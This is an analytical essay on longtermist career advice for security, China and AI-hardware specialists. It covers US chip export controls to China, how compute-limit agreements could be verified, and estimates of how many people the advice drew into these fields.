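Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces the controls to October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the limits because companies such as Nvidia were designing chips that fell just below them. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences worldwide, but that May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

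Chinese companies could then rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power. The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that even half-hearted enforcement would make the rule "a pretty big shift".

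The government's stated aims concern national power. The 2022 controls targeted chips that could support advanced AI and military uses. In announcing the new rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) said it wanted to protect national security while promoting the worldwide use of American technology. Giving developers more time to make AI safe is not one of these aims, so for a longtermist, any extra time is a side effect that officials may give up for reasons unrelated to safety.

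The United States partly combined restriction with cooperation in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and they faced a 25 percent tariff on the way to China. By the end of May, the US government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD.

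Very few of the H200s arrived. In July, Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing was limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and by November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. They were waiting for Beijing's permission, not Washington's. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

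Other chips reached China illegally. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 1 December he acknowledged to members of Congress that some American AI chips had been reaching China, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's, according to one of the members, Gregory Meeks, in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

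### Who gets to spend the lead?

The longtermist case for chip controls extends Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument about theft. A developer that is well ahead has time to stop and test its models, and a rival with fewer chips takes longer to catch up.

There is some evidence that chip controls slow China down. *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war* (Rodriguez, 2024), an 80,000 Hours interview with a specialist in Chinese AI policy, put China one and a half to two years behind the US in language models and named computing power as its main bottleneck, largely because of American controls. That estimate is now old, but in November 2026 Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the state-run Global Times that the gap between the two countries' best models "could persist for quite some time" (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*,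 2026).

However, a single company may be unable to use a lead over China for safety work. Suppose the best American developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but only two months ahead of another American company. If it spends six months on safety tests, the other American company will overtake it, even though the Chinese rival won't. American developers can use the full twelve months only if the government, or an agreement between the companies, makes them all slow down together. Without such an arrangement, export controls might simply let American companies race each other with less foreign competition.

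Controls on the largest clusters also do little about dangerous models that need few chips. Sihao Huang told Rodriguez that China already had enough computing power to train biological design tools, and he worried that China might misuse them or that they might spread. So even strong supporters of controls have reason to want Chinese developers to take safety seriously.

### Do controls make the race worse?

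A government that expects America to keep withholding chips has good reasons to hurry, to hide the chips it has and to build its own chip factories. Those factories could do lasting damage to efforts to govern AI through chips, which rely on a few companies outside China making nearly all of the advanced ones. If China learns to make advanced chips in large numbers, outsiders will lose the ability to count its chips as well as to withhold them.

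Jensen Huang uses part of this argument in favour of selling, and told Congress that a complete ban would push China to expand its own industry. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, claims nearly the reverse, that selling chips would boost China's chipmakers. Each has a commercial interest in his answer, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Both may exaggerate the effect of American sales. Beijing restricted the H200 when it could have had the chips, which suggests that it probably means to build up its own industry whatever Washington decides.

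The claim that controls prevent cooperation had an unusually direct test in November 2026. The day after Washington announced its new rule, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi still met and reached their agreement on military AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

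So new controls don't automatically end talks. But this was one meeting between two leaders who were trying hard to protect a trade truce, and their promises were vague and easy to make. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would require far more trust, and years of chip restrictions could still make Chinese officials refuse them.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Some people want to compete and cooperate at once. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, calls this "managed competition" in a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours republished. He wants the United States to compete hard while keeping enough guardrails to prevent a conflict, and doubts that any grand bargain could end the rivalry. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is more ambitious. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*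 (2026) for a deal in which both countries slow down and each can verify that the other has.

Controls could help with such a deal by giving China something to lose. Suppose China would gain 3 units by secretly breaking an agreement, and would lose access to American chips worth 10 units if inspectors caught it. China would then lose on average by cheating if the chance of detection is above 30 percent. If Chinese factories have replaced half of those chips, the loss is only 5 units, and the chance of detection has to be above 60 percent. If America withholds the chips whether or not China complies, China has nothing to lose and even perfect inspections won't deter it.

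Controls therefore work as a bargaining tool only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for promises about AI. It relaxed them for the H200, but without requiring China to do anything on AI safety. When Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on military AI, he also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff reported. Judging by the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, Beijing also may not want American chips enough to change its behaviour for them.

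China, too, needs a way to hold the United States to its promises. It has one because it can restrict exports of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium. It banned their export to the United States, then temporarily suspended the ban.

### Proving what the chips are doing

Neither side has to trust the other very much if each can check what the other is doing, and people in the three careers can help one another most with this checking. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that rival AI projects and states might use cryptography to show each other how they were using their computing power. In 2020, 80,000 Hours listed similar work among the possible jobs for hardware experts.

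Zabel and Muehlhauser mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stayed below a limit without handing over the model or the data. Zabel and Muehlhauser also mention secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate something from figures they keep secret.

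For example, three developers could find out how much computing power they use in total without disclosing their individual figures. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the three numbers it now holds. These sums add up to the combined total.

The mathematics can't show whether a developer started with an honest figure or has another data centre it never mentioned. People have to match the figures to real chips and look for unreported ones.

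A hypothetical agreement between the United States and China could bar developers in both countries from training any model with more than 10^27 operations for two years. That limit is ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Each country would declare its large data centres and let the other check them with a jointly approved device. China would lose access to American chips if it broke the agreement, and would stop exporting certain minerals if the United States did.

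The chip engineer would begin by working out which data centres are large enough to reach the limit. At 30 percent of their maximum speed, about 53,000 H100s would take the full two years to reach it. A cluster of that size draws more than 65 megawatts, so it is hard to hide, and inspectors could ignore much smaller ones unless their owners had linked them together. She would also warn the negotiators about large stocks of chips, since the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could reach the limit in about nine weeks. If training became much more efficient during the two years, the limit would allow more dangerous models than the negotiators had expected.

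The security specialist would worry about the device because it sits beside some of the country's most valuable secrets, and each government will suspect the other of using it to spy. She would check that it sends out only the agreed measurements, then try to make it report false ones. Her Chinese counterpart would need to run the same tests on an identical device. The specialist would also have to keep protecting model weights, because a country that steals a finished model gets the benefit of a forbidden training run without doing anything the inspectors could detect.

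The China specialist would find out which Chinese agency could order a company to admit inspectors, and which requests would look like espionage. She would compare the English and Chinese texts to make sure that both count further training of an existing model towards the limit. Chinese negotiators would need similar help understanding the US government. They have seen one administration write a worldwide chip rule and the next abandon it days before it was due to take effect, so they would want to know whether the agreement would survive an election.

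Work on export controls could make this agreement harder to reach. An engineer may improve location tracking to catch smugglers, and the same technology could later help verify a treaty. But if Chinese officials first encounter it as a way of enforcing American sanctions, they may not accept either the technology or the engineer as neutral afterwards.

### What the advisers leave open

In its hardware review, 80,000 Hours recognises some of these problems, warning that restricting access to computing power could increase geopolitical tensions or concentrate power. It suggests research on how chip rules fit into world politics. It also suggests finding ways to limit computing power to "responsible and regulable actors", but doesn't explain who would decide whether a Chinese laboratory was responsible. The 2020 list puts export policy advice next to proofs of computing resources as examples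 of useful work, but doesn't mention that one might hinder the other.

The China review warns about racing, and treats American trade restrictions on Chinese laboratories as a problem for their employees' careers. It doesn't discuss whether restricting chips makes cooperation harder. Guests on the 80,000 Hours podcast have argued about export controls at length, but the organization's career reviews give chip experts no guidance on when to help restrict sales and when to work on verification instead.

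80,000 Hours mentions that it could be worth looking for work at Chinese semiconductor companies, though it hasn't investigated the idea. Its readers might therefore work against each other, with one helping the US government decide which machines a Chinese chipmaker may buy and another helping that chipmaker do without the machines it can't.

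## How many people work in these fields, and how many were thought to be needed?

Between 2018 and 2023, the advisers published several estimates of how many specialists these paths needed or already had. Zabel and Muehlhauser made the security estimates, and 80,000 Hours published the rest.

| Path and date | Who counts | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | People in effective altruism with at least three years of relevant study or life in China | At least 10 needed within a few years | Rough guess, based on covering each main topic |
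| China, 2018 | People seriously trying the path | 30 or more | Judgement |
| China, 2018 | A wider network | Over 100 within two years | Judgement |
| Security, 2019 | Security experts in roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk | Demand for about 3–15 at the time, more likely than not over 25 within ten years, "plausibly" over 75 | Judgement |
| China and AI, 2021 | People working full-time on China–Western coordination | Fewer than 100 at work | One upper limit multiplied by another |
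| Hardware, mid-2023 | Full-time equivalents (FTEs) focused on existential risk who forecast AI progress from hardware | 3–12 at work | One author's tally |
| Hardware, mid-2023 | FTEs with the same focus on other compute governance | 10–20 at work | One author's tally |

The 2018 and 2019 figures are mostly for how many people were wanted, while the later ones are for people already working. The two sets use different definitions, so subtracting one from the other would not give the size of a shortage. For example, the ten China experts wanted in 2018 had to know effective altruism well and would together cover pandemics and foreign relations as well as AI, while the 2021 estimate included only people working on AI, whatever their motive.

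Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast how many security experts employers would want, which may be fewer than the world needs them to have. In a February 2024 talk, written up that year as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that keeping out the most capable governments would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought companies had too little incentive to spend that much. His figure doesn't translate into a number of staff, because so much of the budget goes on computers. But if he is even roughly right, a company could fill every security job it advertises and still have far too little security.

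### Ten experts on China

80,000 Hours wanted at least ten China experts so that several people could cover each major area. Its example has only nine, with four people on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else. But near the top of the same guide, it suggests that "up to 10–20" people should develop this expertise. The target is probably best read as one or two dozen people.

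The guide suggests that 30 or more people try the path, which would produce ten experts if about a third succeeded. The network of over 100 is harder to interpret. The guide mentions a WeChat group for Chinese speakers in effective altruism with around 100 members, so the network may have been almost complete if joining a chat group was enough. But 80,000 Hours has edited the guide since 2018, so the group may be newer than the target.

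There appears to be no public count of how many people now meet the three-year standard. EA Forum contributor gpcn wrote that the number of people pursuing careers related to China and global priorities had grown since the guide came out, but didn't say by how much.

The 2021 estimate is easier to check because 80,000 Hours shows its working:

1. Fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance.
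2. Fewer than 10 percent of them are actively trying to improve China–Western coordination.
3. So fewer than 100 people do this work.

The first step is a "best guess", and the second is based on a little data. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours counted 60 staff, affiliates and research fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, and found three who worked on topics related to China. That is 5 percent, which would give 50 people in a field of 1,000.

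The sample was only sixty people, all from two prominent Western organisations. Even if 80,000 Hours had picked them at random from the whole field, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 1 to 14 percent, or 10 to 140 people. Working on a topic related to China is also not the same as working full-time on coordination.

80,000 Hours calculated that there were fewer than 100 people but concluded that there were "only around 100", which turns an upper limit into an estimate. The field is tiny either way, but 80,000 Hours' method values a newcomer by how much she proportionally increases the workforce, so she would do twice as much good in a field of 50 as in a field of 100.

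The estimate is also out of date. The review still gives 2021 as its date, although it now includes a 2026 list of Chinese think tanks and university departments. According to the review, these institutions have thousands of members. Most presumably work on other things, but the total depends heavily on how many don't. If the institutions had 2,000 members and one in twenty worked on cooperation with the West over AI, that would add 100 people.

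As a rough check, a 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 500 FTEs in non-technical work such as governance, research and advocacy, which fits the guess of fewer than 1,000. If 5 to 10 percent of them worked on coordination with China, that would be 25 to 50 people. The count includes eight FTEs at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, ten at the China AI Development and Safety Association and five at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Commenters thought some figures were too low and others too high. One pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical half of the count, and another noted that some large institutes on the list mostly study other subjects.

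### One author's tally of chip experts

Grunewald, who wrote the hardware review for 80,000 Hours, asked some people, added up the specialists he knew of, and raised the upper end to allow for anyone he had missed. His two ranges total 13 to 32 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

This method is better than it sounds, because someone who works in a field of two or three dozen people can know most of the others, and Grunewald did. He was more likely to miss people outside his circle, such as a government engineer who worries about existential risk but has never met anyone else who does.

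The ranges are still wide enough to affect the advice. One more full-time forecaster would increase the workforce by a third if there were three already, but by a twelfth if there were twelve. By 80,000 Hours' reasoning, the newcomer would be four times as valuable in the first case.

Grunewald counted only people motivated by existential risk and left out support staff, so his figures exclude most of those who now decide how governments control chips, including the officials who write export rules and the Nvidia engineers who build location tracking. The number of people working on chip rules may have grown a lot since 2023 without any change in the number Grunewald was trying to count.

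Grunewald didn't estimate how many more experts the field needed. The review says the number is hard to estimate and could change quickly. Researchers told him there was a strong need for hardware expertise in 2023, but they were less sure whether that would still be true five years later, or whether the field needed many more people or only a few. He thought one person could be very valuable because there were aspects of hardware that nobody working on existential risk knew well. The number of experts doesn't show whether such gaps are filled. For example, twenty people who all understand chip design may be less useful than fifteen who include one expert on how factories work.

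The 2025 count of AI safety organisations has no category for chips. It lists 20 FTEs at Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, but doesn't show how many of them focus on hardware. The 2023 tally is therefore still the best available figure, though chip policy has changed a lot since then.

### Security teams at AI companies

In 2022, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that later, when the company had roughly 300 employees, its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, ran "a small team" that handled everything from data to physical security. By February 2024, according to Ladish, the team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022, so this was an outsider's account.

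Anthropic has since published a much larger number, but it counts engineers reassigned within one company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, when the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left their usual work to help with safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

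These transfers were temporary. Each team could return to its old work once it met strict conditions, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, or how large its permanent security team is. Adding all 150 to a count of security specialists at AI companies would include people who had probably gone back to building products by the time Anthropic announced the figure.

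The episode supports the advisers, because Anthropic needed far more security work than its specialists could do. But it also shows that an AI company in a hurry can get some of that work from engineers it already employs. A product engineer can shut down an old system or remove unnecessary access to customer data without years of studying how governments steal secrets. Specialists are probably harder to replace for deciding which of these tasks matter most.

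### What job listings add

Other AI companies have published even less about their security teams, so job listings are the best evidence about the wider industry. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for roles it thinks could help reduce major risks. According to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the board added an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. 80,000 Hours says it has become better at adding jobs over the years, which may explain some of the increase.

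*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers job board listings from March 2023 to March 2026. The board labels each job with the main skills it requires, and 683 of the 3,654 listings had the information security label.

| Employer | All listings | With the security label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI developers | 645 | 314 | 49% |
| Anthropic alone (one of the six) | 253 | About 115 | 45.5% |
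| Universities | 229 | 45 | 20% |
| All employers | 3,654 | 683 | 19% |

The six developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. 80,000 Hours leaves out most of their ordinary jobs, so the table doesn't show that half their vacancies are in security. Of the 314 listings, 129 also had the software engineering label, so not all are for pure security specialists.

Estimating the number of people from job listings is even harder. A company may advertise the same job twice, hire three people through one advertisement, or advertise because somebody has left. It may also fill a job without advertising it, which 80,000 Hours thinks is common for senior posts. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 28 open roles each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but each figure combined safety, policy and security roles.

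The listings are almost no help for the other two paths, because the board's skill labels include law and finance but not China or hardware. A think tank looking for a chip expert would probably label the job "research" and "policy", the same labels it would use for someone studying election law.

### Was the 2019 forecast right?

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that by June 2029 there would be demand for more than 25 security experts in "GCR-reduction-focused roles", and at least plausible that there would be demand for more than 75. They didn't define such a role, so the term might cover every security job at an AI company or only jobs held by people who want to prevent a catastrophe.

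| Which jobs count | Over 25 | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| All security jobs at AI companies | Yes, almost certainly by early 2024 | Very probably by 2026 |
| Only those held by people motivated by catastrophic risk | Unknown | Unknown |

On the generous reading, Anthropic's few dozen security staff were probably enough on their own to pass 25, about five years before the deadline. The evidence for passing 75 is less direct but still strong. Even if only one in four of the 314 listings led to a separate job that still exists, there would be 78 jobs, not counting jobs that 80,000 Hours never listed.

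However, Zabel and Muehlhauser can't have meant every security job at a company that builds AI. They put demand in 2019 at 3 to 15 people, when Google, which owned DeepMind, already employed far more security staff than that. They also recommended Google's security department as a place to train. Leaving out security staff at Google and the other large technology companies doesn't change the first result, because Anthropic alone has more than 25.

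We can't learn much from this success about how good the forecasters were, because "more likely than not" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and lower scores are better. A forecast of 51 percent would score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, while 95 percent would score 0.0025.

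The claim about 75 experts is even harder to score, because something can be plausible and never happen. It was also conditional on AI projects growing, which they have, and on cyberattacks against them becoming much more frequent and sophisticated. There is little public evidence on the second condition. Anthropic said that by April 2026 its Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, but that doesn't show how many attacks there have been.

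Counting people under the strict reading would require knowing why they took their jobs, and AI companies don't publish their security staff's views on catastrophic risk. Ladish reported that about 100 people came to an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and that many more people interested in the problem had approached him and 80,000 Hours. These people may not have had jobs in the field, or may have been working in it before they heard of longtermism.

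If the leading AI companies employed 200 security specialists between them, 13 percent would have to be motivated by catastrophic risk for the forecast of more than 25 to be right on the strict reading, and more than 75 would require 38 percent. To outsiders, 13 percent seems quite likely because many people join companies such as Anthropic out of worry about AI, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

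The forecast's wording falls between the two readings because it describes the role, not the person. An engineer who protects model weights from a foreign government would count even if she took the job for the salary, but a longtermist who protects customers' billing records would not. Clinton told VentureBeat that nothing took up more of his time than protecting Anthropic's model weights, so many of his staff probably qualify. The job board's security label covers both kinds of work, so it can't be used to count the people who qualify at other companies.

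The available evidence can settle only the generous reading, but a newcomer may care more about the strict one. If any competent security engineer can do the work, a field that has grown from 10 people to 200 is much less neglected, and one more person increases it by 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent. If the work depends on people who are worried about catastrophe, the field might have almost as few suitable people as it did in 2019.

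## How many people entered because of the advice?

No one appears to have published a count of the people who went into information security, China work or AI hardware because of the advice. A few people have written that it persuaded them to take a first step. Their accounts stop there, so they don't confirm that anyone reached the kind of job the advisers had in mind.

More people probably entered because of the advice than these few stories suggest, since most people never write about why they changed careers. 80,000 Hours has surveyed thousands of its readers, and surveys of effective altruists suggest that the organization influences many careers. But the published results rarely break this down by career path.

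### What counts as a plan change

80,000 Hours used to measure its success in "plan changes". It counted people who reported that they had shifted their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated each change by how much good they thought 80,000 Hours' help would add. The organisation published its totals since 2013 in its 2018 annual review.

| Rating | Typical example | Recorded by the end of 2018 |
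|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switching degree subject to gain better career capital | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 133 |
| 100 | Moving into a promising job in a priority path | 20 |
| 1,000 | A similar move, with roughly ten times the impact | 1 |

The ratings add up to 2,140 changes but fewer people, because someone whose rating rose from 1 to 10 appears in both rows. According to the review's appendix, also by 80,000 Hours, about a quarter of the changes rated 1 were pledges to give money to charity rather than career changes.

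Many of the other plans had not worked out yet. A rating of 10 often meant that someone had a 10 percent chance, or slightly better, of getting a job that would rate 100. If that were true of all 133, about 13 would get such a job. 80,000 Hours lowered a rating when it learned that someone had dropped a plan, and by the end of 2018 it had downgraded nine of the changes rated 10. Corrections like these changed earlier totals. *80,000 Hours annual review released*, a summary of the 2017 review, gives 19 changes rated 10 for 2016, but a year later the figure was 16.

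The 2018 appendix has the closest thing to a breakdown by path, a chart that sorts the top plan changes by priority path. It came too early to show much about these three careers, because 80,000 Hours had recommended the China path for only ten months and had not yet recommended the other two. People typically reported a plan change about a year after joining its newsletter, and took another two years on average to reach a rating of 100. At that pace, someone who discovered 80,000 Hours through its China guide in February 2018 would have reached 100 in early 2021.

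80,000 Hours also described seven people whose careers it had helped to change. They had moved into areas such as AI policy, AI safety research and biological risk, and none had become a specialist in security, China or chips. 80,000 Hours thought its 2018 articles on new priority paths, including China, had shifted readers' attention. But it had especially noticed many more people talking about careers in operations management, another path it added that year.

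### Why the count can mislead

The number of plan changes 80,000 Hours records depends partly on how hard it looks for them. In 2017, 6,680 people filled in its impact survey. The next year it removed several prominent appeals from its website, and only 3,909 people filled in the survey. The number of new changes rated 1 fell by 23 percent, which 80,000 Hours attributed mainly to putting less effort into tracking them. People who click on a survey about how 80,000 Hours affected their careers are also more likely than other readers to think that it did.

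Self-report is a particular problem when a decision took years. 80,000 Hours found that people usually came across its work in several ways before making a major change, and that almost all of the most valuable changes involved some personal contact. Of 13 people who reported changes rated 100 in 2017 and 2018, five named one-on-one advice as the most important cause, four named a conversation with someone in the community, and two named 80,000 Hours' online research. Of 39 people with changes rated 10 in 2018, 21 named the online research.

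These samples are small, but they are a reason not to expect too much from a published career review. An article may introduce someone to an idea that they act on only after talking to a person who does the job.

Some people would have changed careers anyway. Caleb, a policy adviser in New Zealand who moved to Georgetown University to study security policy, put his chance of being on that path without 80,000 Hours at less than 50 percent. Michael Page, a lawyer who went on to work on AI policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours led him to start working directly on important problems two years earlier, so it deserves credit for two years of his work rather than his whole career.

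80,000 Hours tries to account for what people would have done without its advice. It reduces the value of a plan change by 80 percent or more in some cases and by 20 percent or less in others. If 30 people reported that they had become security specialists because of the advice, an 80 percent reduction would leave the equivalent of six extra specialists, and a 20 percent reduction would leave 24. The right reduction is uncertain because even the people themselves can only guess what they would otherwise have done.

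Dividing the credit between groups is even harder. The 2018 appendix gives the example of a career change worth 50 units of good, where one group spends 49 hours helping the person and another spends one hour. If the change needed both groups, each can claim to have caused all 50 units, which makes 100 in total. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither gets any credit, because the change would have happened without it.

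Adding 80,000 Hours' total to Open Philanthropy's could easily count the same new security engineer twice. Each organization could count a reader who was persuaded by both Zabel and Muehlhauser's post and 80,000 Hours' 2020 list as a success.

### What 80,000 Hours has published since

80,000 Hours decided to replace its points system in 2019, so the totals above predate most of the advice on security and all of the advice on hardware. Many of its later figures measure its reach. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that time spent listening to its podcast doubled between 2020 and 2022, and clicks on its job listings tripled. A click could come from a curious student or a security engineer already looking for a new job.

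Placements are more informative. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high, because people report late or not at all. It had also carried out 491 searches on behalf of employers since 2023, and knew of 24 placements that those searches had some effect on. These totals cover every field it advises on.

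As a very rough estimate, about six of the 142 people would have taken security jobs related to AI, or about 18 if the true total is three times as high. This assumes that placements followed the same proportions as the board's listings. The board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, about 23 percent of them related to AI, and roughly 19 percent of its AI listings in recent years had the security label. The real share could be very different, since people with scarce skills may find jobs more easily. Some of these people were probably in security before they saw the board.

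80,000 Hours' advisers talk to well over a thousand people a year, but they have not tracked this closely either. When Hoskin invited questions from the public in 2023, in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, someone asked how often the team steered people towards or away from AI safety. The reply was that there were no good statistics on what people ended up pursuing.

In another answer, the team suggested security as an option for people who tried technical AI safety research and could not get a job in it. Someone who took that suggestion would have entered security because of 80,000 Hours, but might never have read its security review. A survey limited to the review's influence would not count people who entered this way without reading it.

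### What the surveys asked

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed the group most relevant to this question: people its staff and advisers thought were likely to have especially valuable careers, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. The 217 respondents typically spent around three hours on the questions, which included what had most increased the good they expected to do.

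Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists 80,000 Hours among the influences that did well on several measures, along with effective altruism groups and the writings of Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. When respondents could also credit people they had talked to, organisations received about 40 percent of the credit, specific people 30 percent, and books, blog posts and similar material 15 percent.

The survey came too soon to test the advice on these paths. Rose thinks most of the influence it recorded occurred between 2015 and 2018. The China guide appeared near the end of that period, and the advice on security and hardware came later.

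The survey also grouped careers too broadly to count entrants to these three fields. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. The categories it explains include AI policy and a miscellaneous group for AI forecasters and some staff at AI companies, but none of them is specific to security, China or hardware. A security engineer at OpenAI would probably have gone into the miscellaneous group, and an expert on chip exports into AI policy. Open Philanthropy left some results out of the public report, so its staff may know more. Zabel, who had co-written the security post a year earlier, managed the survey.

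Rose also warns that the data come mainly from success stories. The survey reached few people who had started towards longtermist work and then left. In careers that need years of training, that group could be large. Suppose 50 people began studying security because of the advice, and five of them now protect AI models while 45 work for banks. A survey of people who do longtermist work might reach only the five, making the advice look very successful.

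The Effective Altruism Survey is open to anyone. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 37.1 percent of respondents named the 80,000 Hours website among the largest influences on their ability to do good, just behind personal contacts at 38.7 percent, and 20.6 percent named its podcast. In the same survey, 50.7 percent considered 80,000 Hours important in getting them involved in effective altruism. According to 80,000 Hours, that figure rose to 59 percent in the 2024 edition, in which 34 percent named the organization among the largest influences on their ability to do good.

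80,000 Hours looks even more influential in its own 2022 user survey, in which 61 percent of respondents said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruism resource. Only 7 percent named the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the EA Forum. But people who fill in a survey for 80,000 Hours users are unusually favourable towards it.

Together, these surveys are strong evidence that 80,000 Hours affects people's careers. The Open Philanthropy survey and the Effective Altruism Survey reached different groups, and many respondents to both credited 80,000 Hours. But someone who credited it might have read about AI hardware or learned to compare job offers more carefully. Most of those who named it had probably never considered any of these three careers.

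### People who acted on the advice

The clearest case is a reader at Google who commented under Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post that it had caused them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer, which would begin the following Tuesday. This is strong evidence for a self-report, because the reader named the cause and had already taken a specific step. The rotation was also the kind of training the post recommended.

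The rotation was internal, so the reader presumably worked at Google already, and the post led them to change teams. Someone later asked how the transition had gone and where the reader had ended up, but the thread contains no answer. The reader might now be protecting an AI company's models or might have returned to their old team after six months.

By December 2019, effective altruists considering security careers had a Facebook group. 80,000 Hours collected the details of people who wanted to hear about jobs. A commenter also set up a survey on what was stopping people from entering the field, and staff at both organisations could read the results. These records might show how many people seriously considered security, but the advisers don't appear to have published them.

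Another person took a junior job at a large consulting company after learning that security was considered a promising way to do good. After a year and five projects, they concluded that most of the projects did nothing to improve clients' security. In a typical one, the consultant asked whether the client had installed a certain piece of software, heard that it was too expensive, and wrote a report calling the system insecure. They advised others to teach themselves instead. A count of people who entered the field would include this person, even though they did not think they were doing much good or learning the skills they needed.

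The best-documented case in hardware is a graduate student in quantum computing who wrote *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* after finding the 2020 list. After about 100 hours of research, the student planned to take a course in photonics, which uses light in place of some electronics, do an internship in AI hardware, and apply for a fellowship that places scientists in the US government from September 2022. They then hoped to alternate between technical research and periods in government. Their fallback was a job in quantum computing.

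The list clearly changed what this person spent time on, but whether it changed their career is less clear, because the fallback was close to what they were already doing. Koehler, who had helped create the list and the podcast episode the student relied on, said she would be interested to read an update. In June 2023 the student edited the post to remove outdated material, but didn't say what had happened to the plan.

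The post did influence other people's thinking. An electrical engineering undergraduate who had just learned about the risks of AI asked which career would help most, and leaned towards hardware security. By 2023 the hardware review's reading list included the post, so someone who had read the advice was now a source for it, whether or not they ever took a job in the field.

These accounts include no comparable first-person story for China. The EA Forum contributor gpcn didn't say how much of the growth in China-related careers was due to the 2018 guide, and Jeffrey Ding was already studying Chinese AI policy when 80,000 Hours interviewed him.

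Several other well-known specialists, including Tse, Ladish and Grunewald, helped to produce the advice. Two of the people who replied to the graduate student were also in the field already, one producing hardware forecasts at a research institute and the other a physicist who had worked on several kinds of experimental chip. Counting such people as recruits would get cause and effect backwards. In a field of two or three dozen people, four or five such mistakes would make the advice look much more successful than it was.

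### Other reasons these fields grew

Security jobs would have attracted people without any help from longtermists. The pay was high, and the consultant's employer had more work than staff. Anthropic's security team grew rapidly between 2022 and early 2024, and 80,000 Hours made security a priority path in the middle of that period. But Anthropic would have needed many more security staff even if 80,000 Hours had never mentioned the subject, because the whole company was growing and its models were becoming more valuable to thieves.

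The export controls of October 2022 could also explain why people entered AI hardware careers. Officials needed people who could say which chips to restrict, and chip companies needed people who could work out what they were still allowed to sell. This gave chip experts a reason to move into policy whether or not they worried about AI. 80,000 Hours published its detailed hardware review the following year, so any growth after that could be due to the advice, the controls, or both. The controls also made expertise on China more useful, since someone had to judge how Beijing would respond.

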